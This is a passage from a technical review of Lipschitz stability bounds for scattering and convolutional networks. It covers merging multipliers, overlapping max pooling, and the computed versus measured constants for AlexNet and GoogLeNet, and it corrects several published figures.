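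This result requires the wavelets, because a Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough. Mallat's counterexample is the modulus of the Fourier transform, which never increases distances and does not change when the signal shifts. Stretching a signal by a fraction s moves a short burst of waves from frequency ξ to (1 − s)ξ. If ξ is high, even a tiny stretch can move the burst's spectrum so far that it no longer overlaps the original. Wavelet bands get wider in proportion to their frequency, so after a small stretch the burst stays mostly in the same band. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026) studies such bounds for other filters.

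*Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) measured how shifts and rotations affect a photo-denoising network whose first part is a scattering network, and compared it with DnCNN, a learned convolutional denoiser. Rotating the noisy input by 5° lowered image quality by 7.6 decibels for the scattering-based network and 13.3 for DnCNN. Shifting it by 5 pixels lowered quality by 8.4 and 14.7 decibels, respectively. The paper presents this as evidence of the scattering encoder's Lipschitz stability. But the comparison is between whole networks, so it does not isolate the encoder's effect. If the encoder is responsible, the wavelets are a more likely reason than its Lipschitz constant of 1, which the Fourier modulus also has.

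### Lost differences and the classifier on top

A Lipschitz constant limits how much distances can grow, but not how much they can shrink. If a signal f has no energy at the frequencies that φ lets through, then f and −f have identical features because the modulus removes the sign, even though the signals are 2‖f‖ apart. In the Haar network, adding any wave with two cycles per unit length to an input also changes none of the 40 outputs, because each half of each wavelet covers a whole number of cycles and averages them to zero.

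A lower limit on each layer's gain would prevent the second kind of loss within a layer. Wiatowski and Bölcskei recommend such a limit, although their theorems do not need it. They note that even with it, a whole network can turn a non-zero signal into features that are all zero. Mallat's energy result rules this out, but it does not rule out pairs such as f and −f.

*Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) tested how much information about a photograph is lost in its scattering features. An optimiser adjusted a 256×256-pixel image, starting from noise, until its scattering features matched those of a photograph. With averaging windows of up to 16 pixels, the result resembled the photograph. With windows of 32 or 64 pixels, several corners and borders were wrong even though the features matched almost perfectly. From 128 pixels upwards, only some textures were recognisable.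 A wide window makes the features less sensitive to shifts but also removes information about where things are. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026), which uses scattering features as a baseline for estimating uncertainty on images, says features should ideally be as informative as possible, potentially invertible except for changes such as shifts.

The lost differences matter when a classifier uses the features. If the features of two classes are only 0.01 apart, a classifier needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 100 to give them scores that differ by 1. Rescaling the features does not help, because it changes the effect of a perturbation and the distance between the classes by the same factor.

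Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a classifier of this kind. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on scattering features of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The classifier got 76.4% of unaltered test images right, but only 0.04% after they changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, in repeated small steps that increase the classifier's error. A scattering network with constant 1 cannot lengthen such changes, so any amplification must have happened in the learned layers.

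Adding random noise to the features made the classifier more robust. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 50.8%, but the classifier still labeled 24.0% of images correctly under the same attack and 41.4% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The 24.0% figure is more informative because robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the most successful attack. A network that Su and Kempe trained on adversarial examples, without scattering features, reached 26.2% by the same measure.

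## Small networks with merged channels

The branches of a scattering network stay separate after they split, so a change in one cannot reinforce a change in another. Most other networks merge channels, and several small changes can add up to a large one. Zou and colleagues account for this by applying a multiplier to the Bessel bounds of any layer that merges channels. They tested the result on an artificial network small enough to check by hand.

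### Three kinds of merging

A layer that merges K channels first applies an activation function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 to each channel. Then, at each position, it adds the K results, takes their p-norm or multiplies them. The p-norm of K numbers is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of their absolute values. For p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value.

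Let d_1, …, d_K be the changes in the channels at one position when the input changes. The sum of the channels changes by at most |d_1| + … + |d_K|, whose square is at most K(d_1² + … + d_K²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The multiplier for a sum is therefore K. It cannot be smaller. For example, if three channels each change by 1, their sum changes by 3, so the energy of the change is 3 in the channels and 9 in the sum.

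For a p-norm, the triangle inequality limits the change to the p-norm of the numbers d_1, …, d_K. If p is at least 2, this norm never exceeds their Euclidean length, so the multiplier is 1. If p is below 2, it can be up to K^(1/p − 1/2) times the Euclidean length. Squaring that factor and combining the two cases gives the multiplier K^max(0, 2/p − 1). With three channels, the multiplier is 3 for p = 1, about 1.44 for p = 1.5, and 1 for p at least 2.

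Products need an extra assumption, because raising two factors from 100 to 101 raises their product by 201. Zou and colleagues require the activation functions before a product to stay between −1 and 1. The proof then changes one factor at a time:

ab − a′b′ = a(b − b′) + (a − a′)b′.

Since a and b′ are at most 1 in size, the product changes by at most |d_1| + |d_2|. The same argument works for K factors in K steps, and Cauchy–Schwarz again gives the multiplier K. K is the best possible value. For example, if two factors fall from 1 to 0.99, the product falls by 0.0199, and the energy of this change is 1.98 times the energy of the changes in the factors. Balan and colleagues mention long short-term memory networks, which process sequences, as a practical case. These networks multiply a branch that carries information by a second branch that controls how much gets through.

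A layer's Bessel bounds come from the energy gains of its filters, each scaled by the multiplier of the merge that the filter feeds. For each input channel, we add these gains at every frequency, including the release filter's gain for B1, and take the supremum over frequency. The layer's bound is the largest of these suprema over all input channels.

This rule can give a larger value than the matrix norm used for layers without merging. Suppose a layer filters one channel with (1, −1) and another with (1, 1), then adds the results. If no activation function comes before the sum, the matrix norm applies and B2 is 4, while the merging rule gives 2 · 4 = 8. If the layer takes absolute values before adding, 8 is correct. For example, if the first channel is 1, −1, 1, −1 and the second is 1, 1, 1, 1, both filtered signals have absolute value 2 everywhere, so their sum is 4 everywhere. The output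 energy per sample is 16, which is 8 times the combined input energy of 2. Without the absolute values, the filtered signals have different frequencies and cannot reinforce each other at every sample.

### Pooling as a merge

Pooling combines neighbouring pixels of one channel, but it can be written as a merge of several channels. These channels are shifted copies of the signal, each reduced to every D-th sample.

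Zou and colleagues show how max pooling can be done by merging shifted copies of a signal. Their example uses windows of two samples and a stride of 2 on the signal (1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7). Shifting it by one sample, with wrap-around, gives (3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7, 1). Dropping every second sample leaves (1, 4, 1, 6) from the original and (3, 2, 5, 7) from the shifted copy. Taking the larger number at each position gives (3, 4, 5, 7), the same result as max pooling. The merge with p = ∞ takes the largest absolute value, which equals the maximum after a ReLU because no number is negative. Average pooling works the same way, but sums the copies, scaled by 1/K, instead of taking the maximum.

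In the theory for continuous signals, each of the two copies has half the energy of the original. The multiplier for a maximum is 1, so the energy gain is at most 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. For the average, scaling by 1/2 reduces each copy's energy gain from 1/2 to 1/8, and the multiplier 2 raises it to 1/4, so the total is 1/2. Both values are also correct for sampled signals. They agree with the constants that Wiatowski and colleagues derive directly for pooling over separate blocks of S samples: 1 for the maximum, and √S times the largest weight for a weighted average.

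### When pooling windows overlap

The agreement between continuous and sampled signals ends when the windows overlap. Many networks, including AlexNet, use max pooling with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows share a row or column of pixels. A pixel where a shared row crosses a shared column lies in four windows, so this pooling can double the Euclidean distance between two inputs.

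Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove that max pooling stretches the distance between two inputs by at most √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share a pixel. As long as the same pixels remain the maxima, max pooling acts as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row for the pixel that the window selects. No two columns have a 1 in the same row, so the columns are orthogonal, and the matrix's operator norm is the square root of the largest number of ones in any column, which is at most √n. The selection may change several times along the straight line between two inputs, but max pooling stretches each piece of the line by at most the largest of these norms. The Lipschitz constant is therefore √n. For k×k windows with stride s, n = ⌈k/s⌉², so k = 3 and s = 2 give n = 4 and a constant of 2.

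The continuous formula gives a value here that is too small to bound the energy gain for pixel images. It counts nine copies with a quarter of the energy each, a gain of 9/4, or a factor of 1.5 for distances. But 9/4 is only the average number of windows per pixel. Away from the border, a quarter of the pixels lie in four windows, half lie in two and a quarter lie in one. A worst-case change alters only the pixels that lie in four windows.

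Avant and Morgansen remark that researchers sometimes overlook the effect of overlap. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020), for example, calls max pooling 1-Lipschitz "by definition". It justifies this with an inequality between the maxima of two sets of numbers, which covers only a single window. The paper does include a factor for overlap in average pooling, where omitting it would matter less because averaging shrinks differences. For 3×3 windows with a stride of 2, direct calculation gives average pooling an operator norm of 5/9.

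A lemma in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) had already given the correct result for max pooling. If no entry lies in more than m windows, the Lipschitz constant in any p-norm is at most m^(1/p). For p = 2 and m = 4, this bound is again 2. The bound approaches 1 as p grows, so overlap between windows does not increase it when a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any pixel.

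Later methods also depend on the pooling constant. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) assigns a weight to each channel at a max-pooling layer, and its condition for passing the weights through the layer contains the square of this constant. According to the paper, the constant is 1 in the common case where window size and stride are equal. Using 1 for 3×3 windows with stride 2 would make the limit on energy too small by a factor of 4 at every such layer.

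*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead builds large windows from maxima of two numbers. A 3×3 window with stride 1 requires two passes along the rows and two along the columns. Each pass has a constant of √2, because every number enters two maxima, so the four passes together give a bound of 4. The exact constant is 3, since a pixel can lie in nine windows. For 5×5 windows, the bound is 16 and the exact constant is 5. According to the paper, the recursive construction may cause problems for large windows.

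### A four-layer example

The test network of Zou and colleagues has one-dimensional signals, releases features from every layer, and contains both p-norms, with p = 2, and a product. It works as follows:

1. The first layer releases a smoothed copy of the input and applies four filters to it. One result continues alone, and a 2-norm merges the other three.
2. The second layer releases smoothed copies of these two signals. It applies three filters to the first and two to the second. A 2-norm merges two results from the first signal with one from the second.
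3. The third layer multiplies this merged signal by the other result from the second signal. It releases a smoothed copy of the one result that is left.
4. The fourth layer releases a smoothed copy of the product.

The 2-norms have multiplier 1. The third layer has no filters of its own before the product, which is the same as filters with gain 1, so the multiplier for two factors makes its B2 equal to 2. Zou and colleagues print these Bessel bounds:

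| Layer | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e^(−1/3) ≈ 1.433 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2e^(−1/3) ≈ 1.433 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recursion for the linear program starts at the last layer:

V_4 = 1, V_3 = 0 + 2 · 1 = 2, V_2 = 0.433 + 2 = 2.433, V_1 = 0.433 + 2.433 = 2.866.

In the worst case, the first two layers each release 0.433 units of energy and pass on one unit, which the product then doubles. The product formula gives 1.433 · 1.433 · 2 · 1 = 8e^(−2/3) ≈ 4.107, which the paper prints as 4.102. The sum formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. As limits on distances, the linear program gives 1.693, the product formula 2.027 and the sum formula 2.236, so the linear program's bound is about a sixth lower than the better of the two formulas.

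The printed Bessel bounds do not match the printed filters, however. In the first layer, the release filter and the nearest main filter overlap in a narrow band, and at its centre both have a Fourier transform of e^(−1/3). Adding the two transforms gives 2e^(−1/3), but the definition of B1 adds their squares, which gives 2e^(−2/3) ≈ 1.027. In the second layer, the release filter and a main filter both reach 1 at frequency 1.5, so B1 there is 2. With these values the recursion gives

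V_3 = 2, V_2 = 1 + 2 = 3, V_1 = 0.027 + 3 = 3.027,

or 1.740 for distances. The value of 2.866 is correct for the printed table, but the theorem does not establish it for the filters. The two formulas are unaffected. The sum formula does not use B1, and in the product formula the two errors cancel, since 1.027 · 2 equals 1.433². With the corrected bounds, the linear program's advantage over the product formula falls to about a seventh.

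Balan's 2025 slides give a lower figure of 2.299 for the same network and filters. They take B1 as 1.433 and B2 as 1 in the third layer as well, which leaves out the doubling at the product. Under the paper's multiplier rule, 2.299 is therefore too low to be a proven bound for this network.

### The 2017 filters and a measured ratio

In 2017, Balan and colleagues used the same network structure with different filters and also measured how far its outputs move. In each layer, the filters that act on the same signal respond to separate frequency bands, so their gains never add up, and each filter's largest gain is 1. The relevant Bessel bounds are therefore all 1 except in the third layer, where the product again contributes a factor of 2. This makes the squared bound 2, so no output distance should exceed √2 ≈ 1.414 times the input distance. The linear program would give the same value because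 no layer amplifies energy by splitting it.

For comparison, the paper bounds each output separately with the chain rule, which follows every route from the input to that output. This calculation uses the L1 norm of each filter, the area under its absolute value, and gives an upper bound of 98.3 on the Lipschitz constant. The paper prints the square of this bound as 966.26, but the square root of 966.26 is 31.1. The decimal point is probably misplaced, and the intended number was 9,662.6. Putting the printed norms into the printed formula gives about 9,799, or 99.0 after taking the square root.

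Nearly 97% of that total comes from a single output, the product, where most of the routes meet. The limit is loose for the same two reasons as in the Haar example. Most of the L1 norms are slightly above 2, although every filter has operator norm 1. Replacing the L1 norms with 1 lowers the chain-rule limit from 99.0 to √76 ≈ 8.7. The rest of the looseness comes from counting the full energy on every route.

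The measurement used a million pairs of random signals, each with about 40 random values that the experimenters then resampled on a finer grid. The measured ratio was 1.1937. If the bound of √2 holds, the Lipschitz constant lies between 1.1937 and √2 (about 1.414), a much narrower range than the chain rule gives. The measurement also confirms that the product amplifies differences, because the network's bound would be 1 without the product.

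The bound of √2 is less certain to hold for all the inputs the theorem covers. The theorem assumes inputs of at most 1 in absolute value and filters with L1 norms of at most 1, so that both factors of the product stay within 1. Balan and colleagues state that their example satisfies these conditions, but the printed norms range from 1.83 to 2.64. With these filters, an input of size 1 could produce factors well above 1, and the multiplier 2 would no longer be guaranteed to be large enough. Following the L1 norms through the network shows that neither factor can exceed 10.09 times the largest absolute input value. Restricting inputs to at most 0.099 in absolute value therefore keeps both factors within 1, and the bound of √2 holds.

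### Skip connections

The multiplier for a sum is exact when the channels can change independently, but in many networks they cannot. For example, a skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of a branch that processes the same input. ResNet50 consists largely of blocks with skip connections.

Suppose the branch is a convolution with operator norm σ followed by a ReLU. In the merging framework, the skip is a filter with gain 1, the branch's filter has a largest energy gain of σ², and the sum has K = 2. The squared bound for the block is then

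2(1 + σ²).

The triangle inequality gives a different value. The skip moves by the input distance and the branch by at most σ times that distance, so the output moves by at most 1 + σ times the input distance. The squared bound is (1 + σ)². Subtracting it from the framework's value leaves

2(1 + σ²) − (1 + σ)² = (1 − σ)²,

so the triangle inequality gives the smaller bound unless σ is exactly 1.

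The difference is proportionally largest when the branch is very weak or very strong. A branch with σ = 0 does nothing, yet the framework still gives the block a factor of √2 for distances. With σ = 0.1, the factor is 1.42 under the framework and 1.1 under the triangle inequality. ResNet50 has 16 blocks, and if each had σ = 0.1, the products would be about 277 and 4.6.

The excess arises because the multiplier K treats all channels alike, and Cauchy–Schwarz allows unequal multipliers too. For any positive numbers l_1, …, l_K whose reciprocals add up to at most 1,

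(|d_1| + … + |d_K|)² ≤ l_1 d_1² + … + l_K d_K².

Setting every l_k to K gives the multiplier of Zou and colleagues. For a skip connection, one can instead use the multipliers 1 + σ for the skip and 1 + 1/σ for the branch. The block's squared bound is then (1 + σ) + (1 + 1/σ)σ² = (1 + σ)², the same as the triangle inequality gives. The rest of the linear program's proof stays the same, so one can choose the multipliers separately for each merge.

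## AlexNet: the computed bound against measured sensitivity

AlexNet is a chain of layers with no skip connections, and only its last layer outputs features, so the linear program gives the norm-product bound. Zou and colleagues computed this bound to be about 2,500. They then compared a million pairs of photographs and found that the distance between two photographs' features was never more than 0.0073 times the distance between the photographs.

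### The network and its layer constants

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Zou and colleagues used a version from the MatConvNet software library, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Its input is a colour image of 227×227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers between 0 and 255. They took the features after the last convolutional layer and left out the fully connected layers. This version lacks the original network's response normalisation, which scales each value down when neighbouring channels are very active.

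Szegedy and colleagues had published the first table of AlexNet's layer norms in 2013, for the original network. The two sets of values are:

| Layer | Filters | Stride | Szegedy and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 of 11×11 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.2628 |
| 2 | 256 of 5×5 | 1 | 10 | 6.7761 |
| 3 | 384 of 3×3 | 1 | 7 | 6.5435 |
| 4 | 384 of 3×3 | 1 | 7.5 | 13.3898 |
| 5 | 256 of 3×3 | 1 | 11 | 16.0937 |
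| Product | | | 15,881 | 2,511 |

The values for a single layer are hard to compare, because gain can move from one layer to another. If we double the weights and biases of one layer and halve the weights of the next, the network still computes the same function, because the ReLU between them preserves the factor of 2. The product of all the constants also stays the same.

The product depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the first layer needs weights 255 times larger to produce the same outputs. On that scale, the first constant of Zou and colleagues would be 67 and their product about 640,000. Szegedy and colleagues used values from 0 to 1 when they searched for adversarial examples, but they give no scale for their table. Depending on that scale, their product is either six times larger than that of Zou and colleagues or forty times smaller.

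They also list norms of 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected layers, which would raise their product to about 790,000. Figures for "AlexNet" vary this widely because the weights, the input scale and the choice of output layer all differ. Avant and Morgansen obtained 174 million for another trained version, with the fully connected layers included, using a later estimator called SeqLip.

### Pooling and stride

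The five constants multiply to exactly the 2.51 × 10³ that Zou and colleagues report, so their figure covers only the convolutions. AlexNet also applies max pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5, with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2. Because the windows overlap, each pooling step can double a distance. Szegedy and colleagues, whose method the later calculation follows, assume that max pooling never increases distances.

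Two of the pooling steps come before the last convolution. Including them multiplies the product by 4, giving 10,044. If the features are the output of the third pooling step, which the paper's appendix includes in its calculations, the factor is 8 and the result is 20,088. Because 2,511 omits these factors, it is not a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The first layer's constant may also be too small. This layer has a stride of 4, and Szegedy and colleagues' printed formula for strided layers divides the filters' Fourier transforms by the square of the stride. For example, a filter with a single weight of 1 and a stride of 4 copies every fourth pixel in each direction. Its operator norm is 1, because an image can be zero everywhere except at the copied pixels. The formula instead combines 16 frequencies into a row with 16 entries of 1/16, which has length 1/4. Dividing by the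 stride gives entries of 1/4 and the correct length of 1.

Zou and colleagues cite this method without printing their own version of the formula. If they divided by the square of the stride, the first layer's constant should be 1.05 instead of 0.2628, and every product that uses 0.2628 is four times too small. The first layer would then not shrink every signal.

The linear program gives 2,511 for the printed constants. The paper attributes this value to the product formula, but that formula replaces any constant below 1 with 1 and would give 9,555.

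### Ratios between pairs of photographs

For the first measurement, Zou and colleagues drew a million random pairs of images from ImageNet and divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between the images. The largest ratio was 0.00732. At that ratio, two photographs that differ by about 80 brightness levels at a typical pixel, and so are about 31,000 apart, have features about 230 apart. The paper's introduction calls the largest ratio a ratio of energies, but it is a ratio of distances. The ratio of energies is its square, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

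The computed value of 2,511 is about 340,000 times the measured ratio. To see how much the ReLUs contribute to this gap, Zou and colleagues replaced each one with the identity function and repeated the measurement. The largest ratio rose by a factor of 12, to 9.08 × 10⁻². The norm-product bound is the same for both networks, so without ReLUs it is still about 28,000 times the measured ratio.

Ratios from random pairs of inputs can be weak lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh compared them with the largest local constant at the same points, using a small fully connected network with 40-dimensional inputs. Late in training, the largest ratio was 8.8 and the largest local constant was 19.4. Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images.

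### Local constants

The second measurement by Zou and colleagues examines one image at a time. Near a given image, a network with ReLUs and max pooling is linear apart from a constant shift, as long as no ReLU switches on or off and no pooling window selects a different pixel. The local Lipschitz constant is then the operator norm of a single matrix. They find it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network, and record which ReLUs are active (have a positive output) and which pixel each pooling window selects.
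2. Write each convolution as a matrix. Delete the rows for outputs that a ReLU sets to zero or that no window selects, along with the corresponding columns of the next matrix.
3. Multiply the remaining matrices and take the largest singular value of the product.

A network with two inputs, a and b, shows the effect of the deletions. Its first layer computes a − b and a + b and applies a ReLU to each. Its second layer doubles the first result and adds the second. At the input (1, 2), a − b is negative, so the ReLU deletes its row and the network computes a + b, with a local constant of √2 ≈ 1.41. At (2, 1), both units are active and the network computes 3a − b, with a local constant of √10 ≈ 3.16.

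When pooling windows overlap, several can select the same pixel. The next layer then receives several copies of that pixel, so the matrix must repeat its row. The description of pooling as deletion omits this, but the appendix writes pooling as a matrix with one row per window, which includes the copies.

Zou and colleagues applied the method to 500 random ImageNet photographs. The local constants lay between 0.2 and 1.6, and the table of results gives a maximum of 1.44. The product of the layer constants is about 1,740 times this maximum, or about 7,000 times if it includes the first two pooling steps.

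They also checked that real perturbations reach these values. For an image, they took the direction that the local matrix stretches most, moved a distance h along it and divided the size of the change in the features by h. The quotient approached the local constant slowly as h approached zero, and was much smaller at larger distances.

### From 2,511 to 1.44

Zou and colleagues give two reasons the bound is so far above the ratios they measured, and both apply to the local constants. One is the mismatch between successive layers, which *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) also gives as a reason the norm product is a poor estimate. Because the losses from small mismatches multiply, an average loss of a factor of 6.5 at each of the four junctions between five layers would account for the whole difference between 2,511 and 1.44.

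The other reason is that the ReLUs and max pooling discard much of the signal, which the norm product doesn't account for. On average, 41% of the units are active in the first layer, and 32%, 36%, 27% and 19% in the next four.

Assuming that a change in the signal has its energy spread evenly over active and inactive units gives a rough estimate of how much each reason contributes. A layer with a share p of active units would then multiply the change's length by √p. The five layers together would shrink it by a factor of 20, leaving a factor of about 87 for mismatch and pooling. But the local constant is for the most amplified direction, which may have more of its energy in active units, so the ReLUs may account for less than a factor of 20 and the mismatch for more than this estimate suggests.

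The local method accounts for both effects because it multiplies the matrices of the active units before taking the norm. But the active units differ from image to image, so each result applies only near the image it was computed for.

### From 1.44 to 0.0073

The largest local constant is about 200 times the largest ratio between photographs. Zou and colleagues describe this gap as about three orders of magnitude, but it is closer to two. The gap is consistent with their proof that the Lipschitz constant on a convex set of inputs equals the largest local constant. The proof covers all pairs of inputs, including extremely close pairs, and two random photographs are never close.

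The relation between the two measurements follows from the chain of matrices. Near any input, apart from exceptional ones where a ReLU or a window is about to switch, the network acts on small changes through the matrix

F = P₅D₅T₅ · P₄D₄T₄ · P₃D₃T₃ · P₂D₂T₂ · P₁D₁T₁.

This matrix is called the Jacobian. T_m is the convolution of layer m. D_m is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. P_m selects one pixel per pooling window and is the identity in layers 3 and 4, which have no pooling.

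Now move in a straight line from one photograph, f₀, to another, f₁. The convolutions stay fixed, but D_m and P_m change at certain points, which divide the line into pieces. On each piece, the features change by F times the change in the image. Adding up the pieces gives

Φ(f₁) − Φ(f₀) = F* (f₁ − f₀),

where Φ stands for the network and F* is the average of F along the line, with each piece weighted by its length. This equation is exact, and the ratio for the pair cannot exceed the norm of F*.

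An average of matrices can have a much smaller norm than the matrices themselves. For example, the matrix that keeps only the first coordinate of a vector and the one that keeps only the second both have norm 1, but their average has norm 1/2. The same happens along the line if the most sensitive direction keeps changing. Zou and colleagues conclude from the gap that this direction varies greatly between photographs, because different images activate different units.

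The difference between two photographs also need not point in a sensitive direction. In a space with 154,587 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/393 along any given direction. Nothing aligns the differences between photographs with the direction the network amplifies most, although they are not random either. Even a linear network could therefore have an operator norm far above any ratio measured between photographs. The lower dimension may also help explain why the corresponding gap was only about a factor of two in Khromov and Singh's 40-dimensional example.

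### The averaged-Jacobian model

Zou and colleagues tested their explanation by estimating F* for a typical pair of photographs. Their model makes three assumptions:

- The average of F along the line equals its expected value when D_m and P_m are random.
- All of these random matrices are independent of one another, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values.
- Within a layer, every unit is active with the same probability p_m, and each pooling window selects each of its nine pixels equally often.

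Under the third assumption, the expected value of D_m is p_m times the identity, and max pooling becomes average pooling. This makes the random network linear, so its norm can be computed directly.

They estimated the probabilities from images on the lines between 10,000 pairs of photographs. The values for layers 1 to 5 were 0.4115, 0.3184, 0.3587, 0.2733 and 0.1943. They also recorded how often each position in a pooling window held the selected pixel. These frequencies averaged 1/9, as they must when each window selects one pixel out of nine. The individual frequencies clustered around this average, which is better evidence that the nine positions are equally likely to be selected.

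The largest singular value of the resulting matrix is 1.78 × 10⁻², which is 2.4 times the measured ratio of 7.32 × 10⁻³. The largest local constant is about 200 times the measured ratio.

Each averaged D_m is a number times the identity, so these numbers factor out of the product, and together they multiply to about 0.0025. Dividing 0.0178 by this factor gives about 7.1, the norm of the five convolutions with average pooling and no ReLUs. Average pooling has norm 5/9 for these windows, so the corresponding norm product is 2,511 · (5/9)³ ≈ 431, about 60 times too large. No unit is ever inactive in this linear network, so the gap is due entirely to mismatched directions.

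For the network in which Zou and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with the identity, every p_m is 1, so the model, with the same numbers, gives a norm of 7.1. The measured ratio was 0.0908, about 80 times smaller. Removing the ReLUs raises the norm by a factor of 400 in the model, but it raised the largest measured ratio by a factor of only 12.

Two errors in opposite directions could explain why the model comes so close for the original network. First, the largest singular value measures amplification in the most amplified direction, and the differences between photographs probably lie far from that direction. This makes the model's value too high with or without ReLUs. Second, the model treats the active units as a random selection, which can exaggerate how much the ReLUs shrink a difference. Suppose one unit is active for both photographs and changes by 5, while another is inactive for both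 and would have changed by 0.5 without the ReLU. Half the units are active, so the model halves both changes and gives a length of about 2.5. The actual length is 5, because the larger change passes through in full.

The paper acknowledges that independence fails for any specific pair of images, but argues that it becomes more plausible over a large dataset. The model therefore explains typical behaviour, but it cannot serve as a bound because averaging over many pairs removes the exceptional cases that a Lipschitz constant must cover. In the local measurements, a small change in the right direction near one of the 500 photographs moves the features 1.44 times as far as the image, about 80 times what the model gives.

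### How close 1.44 is to the Lipschitz constant

Zou and colleagues call the estimate from 500 photographs "nearly tight". They base this on separate samples of 50 photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, and 50 images of random Gaussian noise. The local constants for the tench photographs covered the same range as those for the 500 mixed photographs. The constants for noise were much closer together, and their average was significantly lower.

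These results suggest that the range is stable for ordinary photographs and that random noise does not produce the largest values. They reveal little about the maximum, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the most sensitive of all possible images, including those unlikely to be photographed or generated at random. Neither experiment included a search for such an image, for instance by adjusting the pixels step by step to increase the local constant.

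Even among ImageNet photographs, some may have a larger local constant than the maximum found in the 500 samples. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% do. In a collection of 1.2 million images, that could still be about 7,000 photographs, and the sample sets no limit on how large their constants are. The sample was small because each image needs its own matrix calculation. Khromov and Singh estimate that for ResNet50, computing the local constants at every ImageNet photograph would take almost as much computation as training the network.

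Their later experiments support the idea that local constants vary little near photographs. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they computed the local constant at every image in ImageNet. They took the 1,000 photographs with the largest values and blended them into a million new images. The blends had larger local constants on the whole, but by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, adversarially perturbing the training images raised the largest value only slightly.

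Khromov and Singh suggest a reason for this. In their toy classifier, the function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to the training points. AlexNet's lower constants for noise are consistent with this explanation, although its features come from a layer well before the class scores.

The ResNet18 evidence comes from a different network and uses blended or perturbed photographs, which are still near real ones. It makes 1.44 a reasonable estimate of the order of magnitude of AlexNet's largest local constant near natural images, which Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant. Over all possible images, the measurements show only that the constant is at least about 1.44. The upper bound is still 10,044 or more, depending on where the features are taken and how the first layer's norm was computed.

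Later estimators involve the same trade-off between accuracy and proof. CLEVER, for example, samples slopes and uses extreme value theory to estimate their local maximum. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that CLEVER's estimates are often tight but come without a formal certificate.

Avant and Morgansen have since computed upper bounds for AlexNet that are proven to hold within a chosen distance of an image. They also delete inactive units, but only those that no perturbation of that size can activate. Their bounds are well below the norm product for small perturbations and approach it as the distance grows and fewer units are certain to stay inactive.

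## GoogLeNet: the effect of depth on the bound

GoogLeNet is a 22-layer image classifier that set a record on ImageNet in 2014. Zou and colleagues computed a bound of 9.67×10¹² for it, almost four billion times their bound for AlexNet. The bound is so large because it is a product of 21 factors, compared with five for AlexNet, and not because any single layer contributes an especially large factor.

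### The inception module

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built most of GoogLeNet from nine blocks called inception modules. Each module sends the same feature maps through four parallel branches:

- a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each pixel
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 5×5 convolution
- 3×3 max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution.

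The module then places the outputs of all four branches side by side as separate channels.

The 1×1 convolutions before the larger filters save computation. In the first module, the input has 192 channels and the 5×5 branch outputs 32. Applying 5×5 filters directly would take 25 · 192 · 32 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the 192 channels to 16 first takes 3,072 weights, and the 5×5 filters then need only 12,800.

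Zou and colleagues treat each module as two layers. One contains the reductions, and the other contains the larger convolutions and collects the outputs. The nine modules give 18 layers, and the three ordinary convolutions before them bring the total to 21. Zou and colleagues leave out the 22nd layer, the fully connected one at the end.

The module doesn't add the channels together, so collecting the outputs needs no merging multiplier. But splitting the module into two layers loosens the bound in a way that a plain chain avoids, because the calculation pairs the strongest first step with the strongest second step even when they lie on different branches. For example, if one branch amplifies a signal by 3 and then by 1, while another amplifies it by 1 and then by 3, each branch triples the signal. The combined output is therefore √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2 times as long as the input. The two-layer calculation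 gives √(9 + 1) = √10 for the first layer and 3 for the second, a product of about 9.5.

### Twenty-one factors

GoogLeNet outputs features only at the end, so the linear program again returns the norm-product bound. The table shows how the product grows through the network.

| Part of the network | Layer constants | Combined factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three convolutions | 5.86, 3.41, 3.03 | 60.7 | 61 |
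| Module 1 | 3.66, 5.29 | 19.4 | 1,174 |
| Module 2 | 3.80, 7.64 | 29.0 | 3.4×10⁴ |
| Module 3 | 2.66, 6.01 | 16.0 | 5.5×10⁵ |
| Module 4 | 2.64, 5.10 | 13.5 | 7.4×10⁶ |
| Module 5 | 2.98, 5.54 | 16.5 | 1.2×10⁸ |
| Module 6 | 3.18, 6.77 | 21.5 | 2.6×10⁹ |
| Module 7 | 2.21, 6.53 | 14.4 | 3.8×10¹⁰ |
| Module 8 | 2.29, 5.56 | 12.7 | 4.8×10¹¹ |
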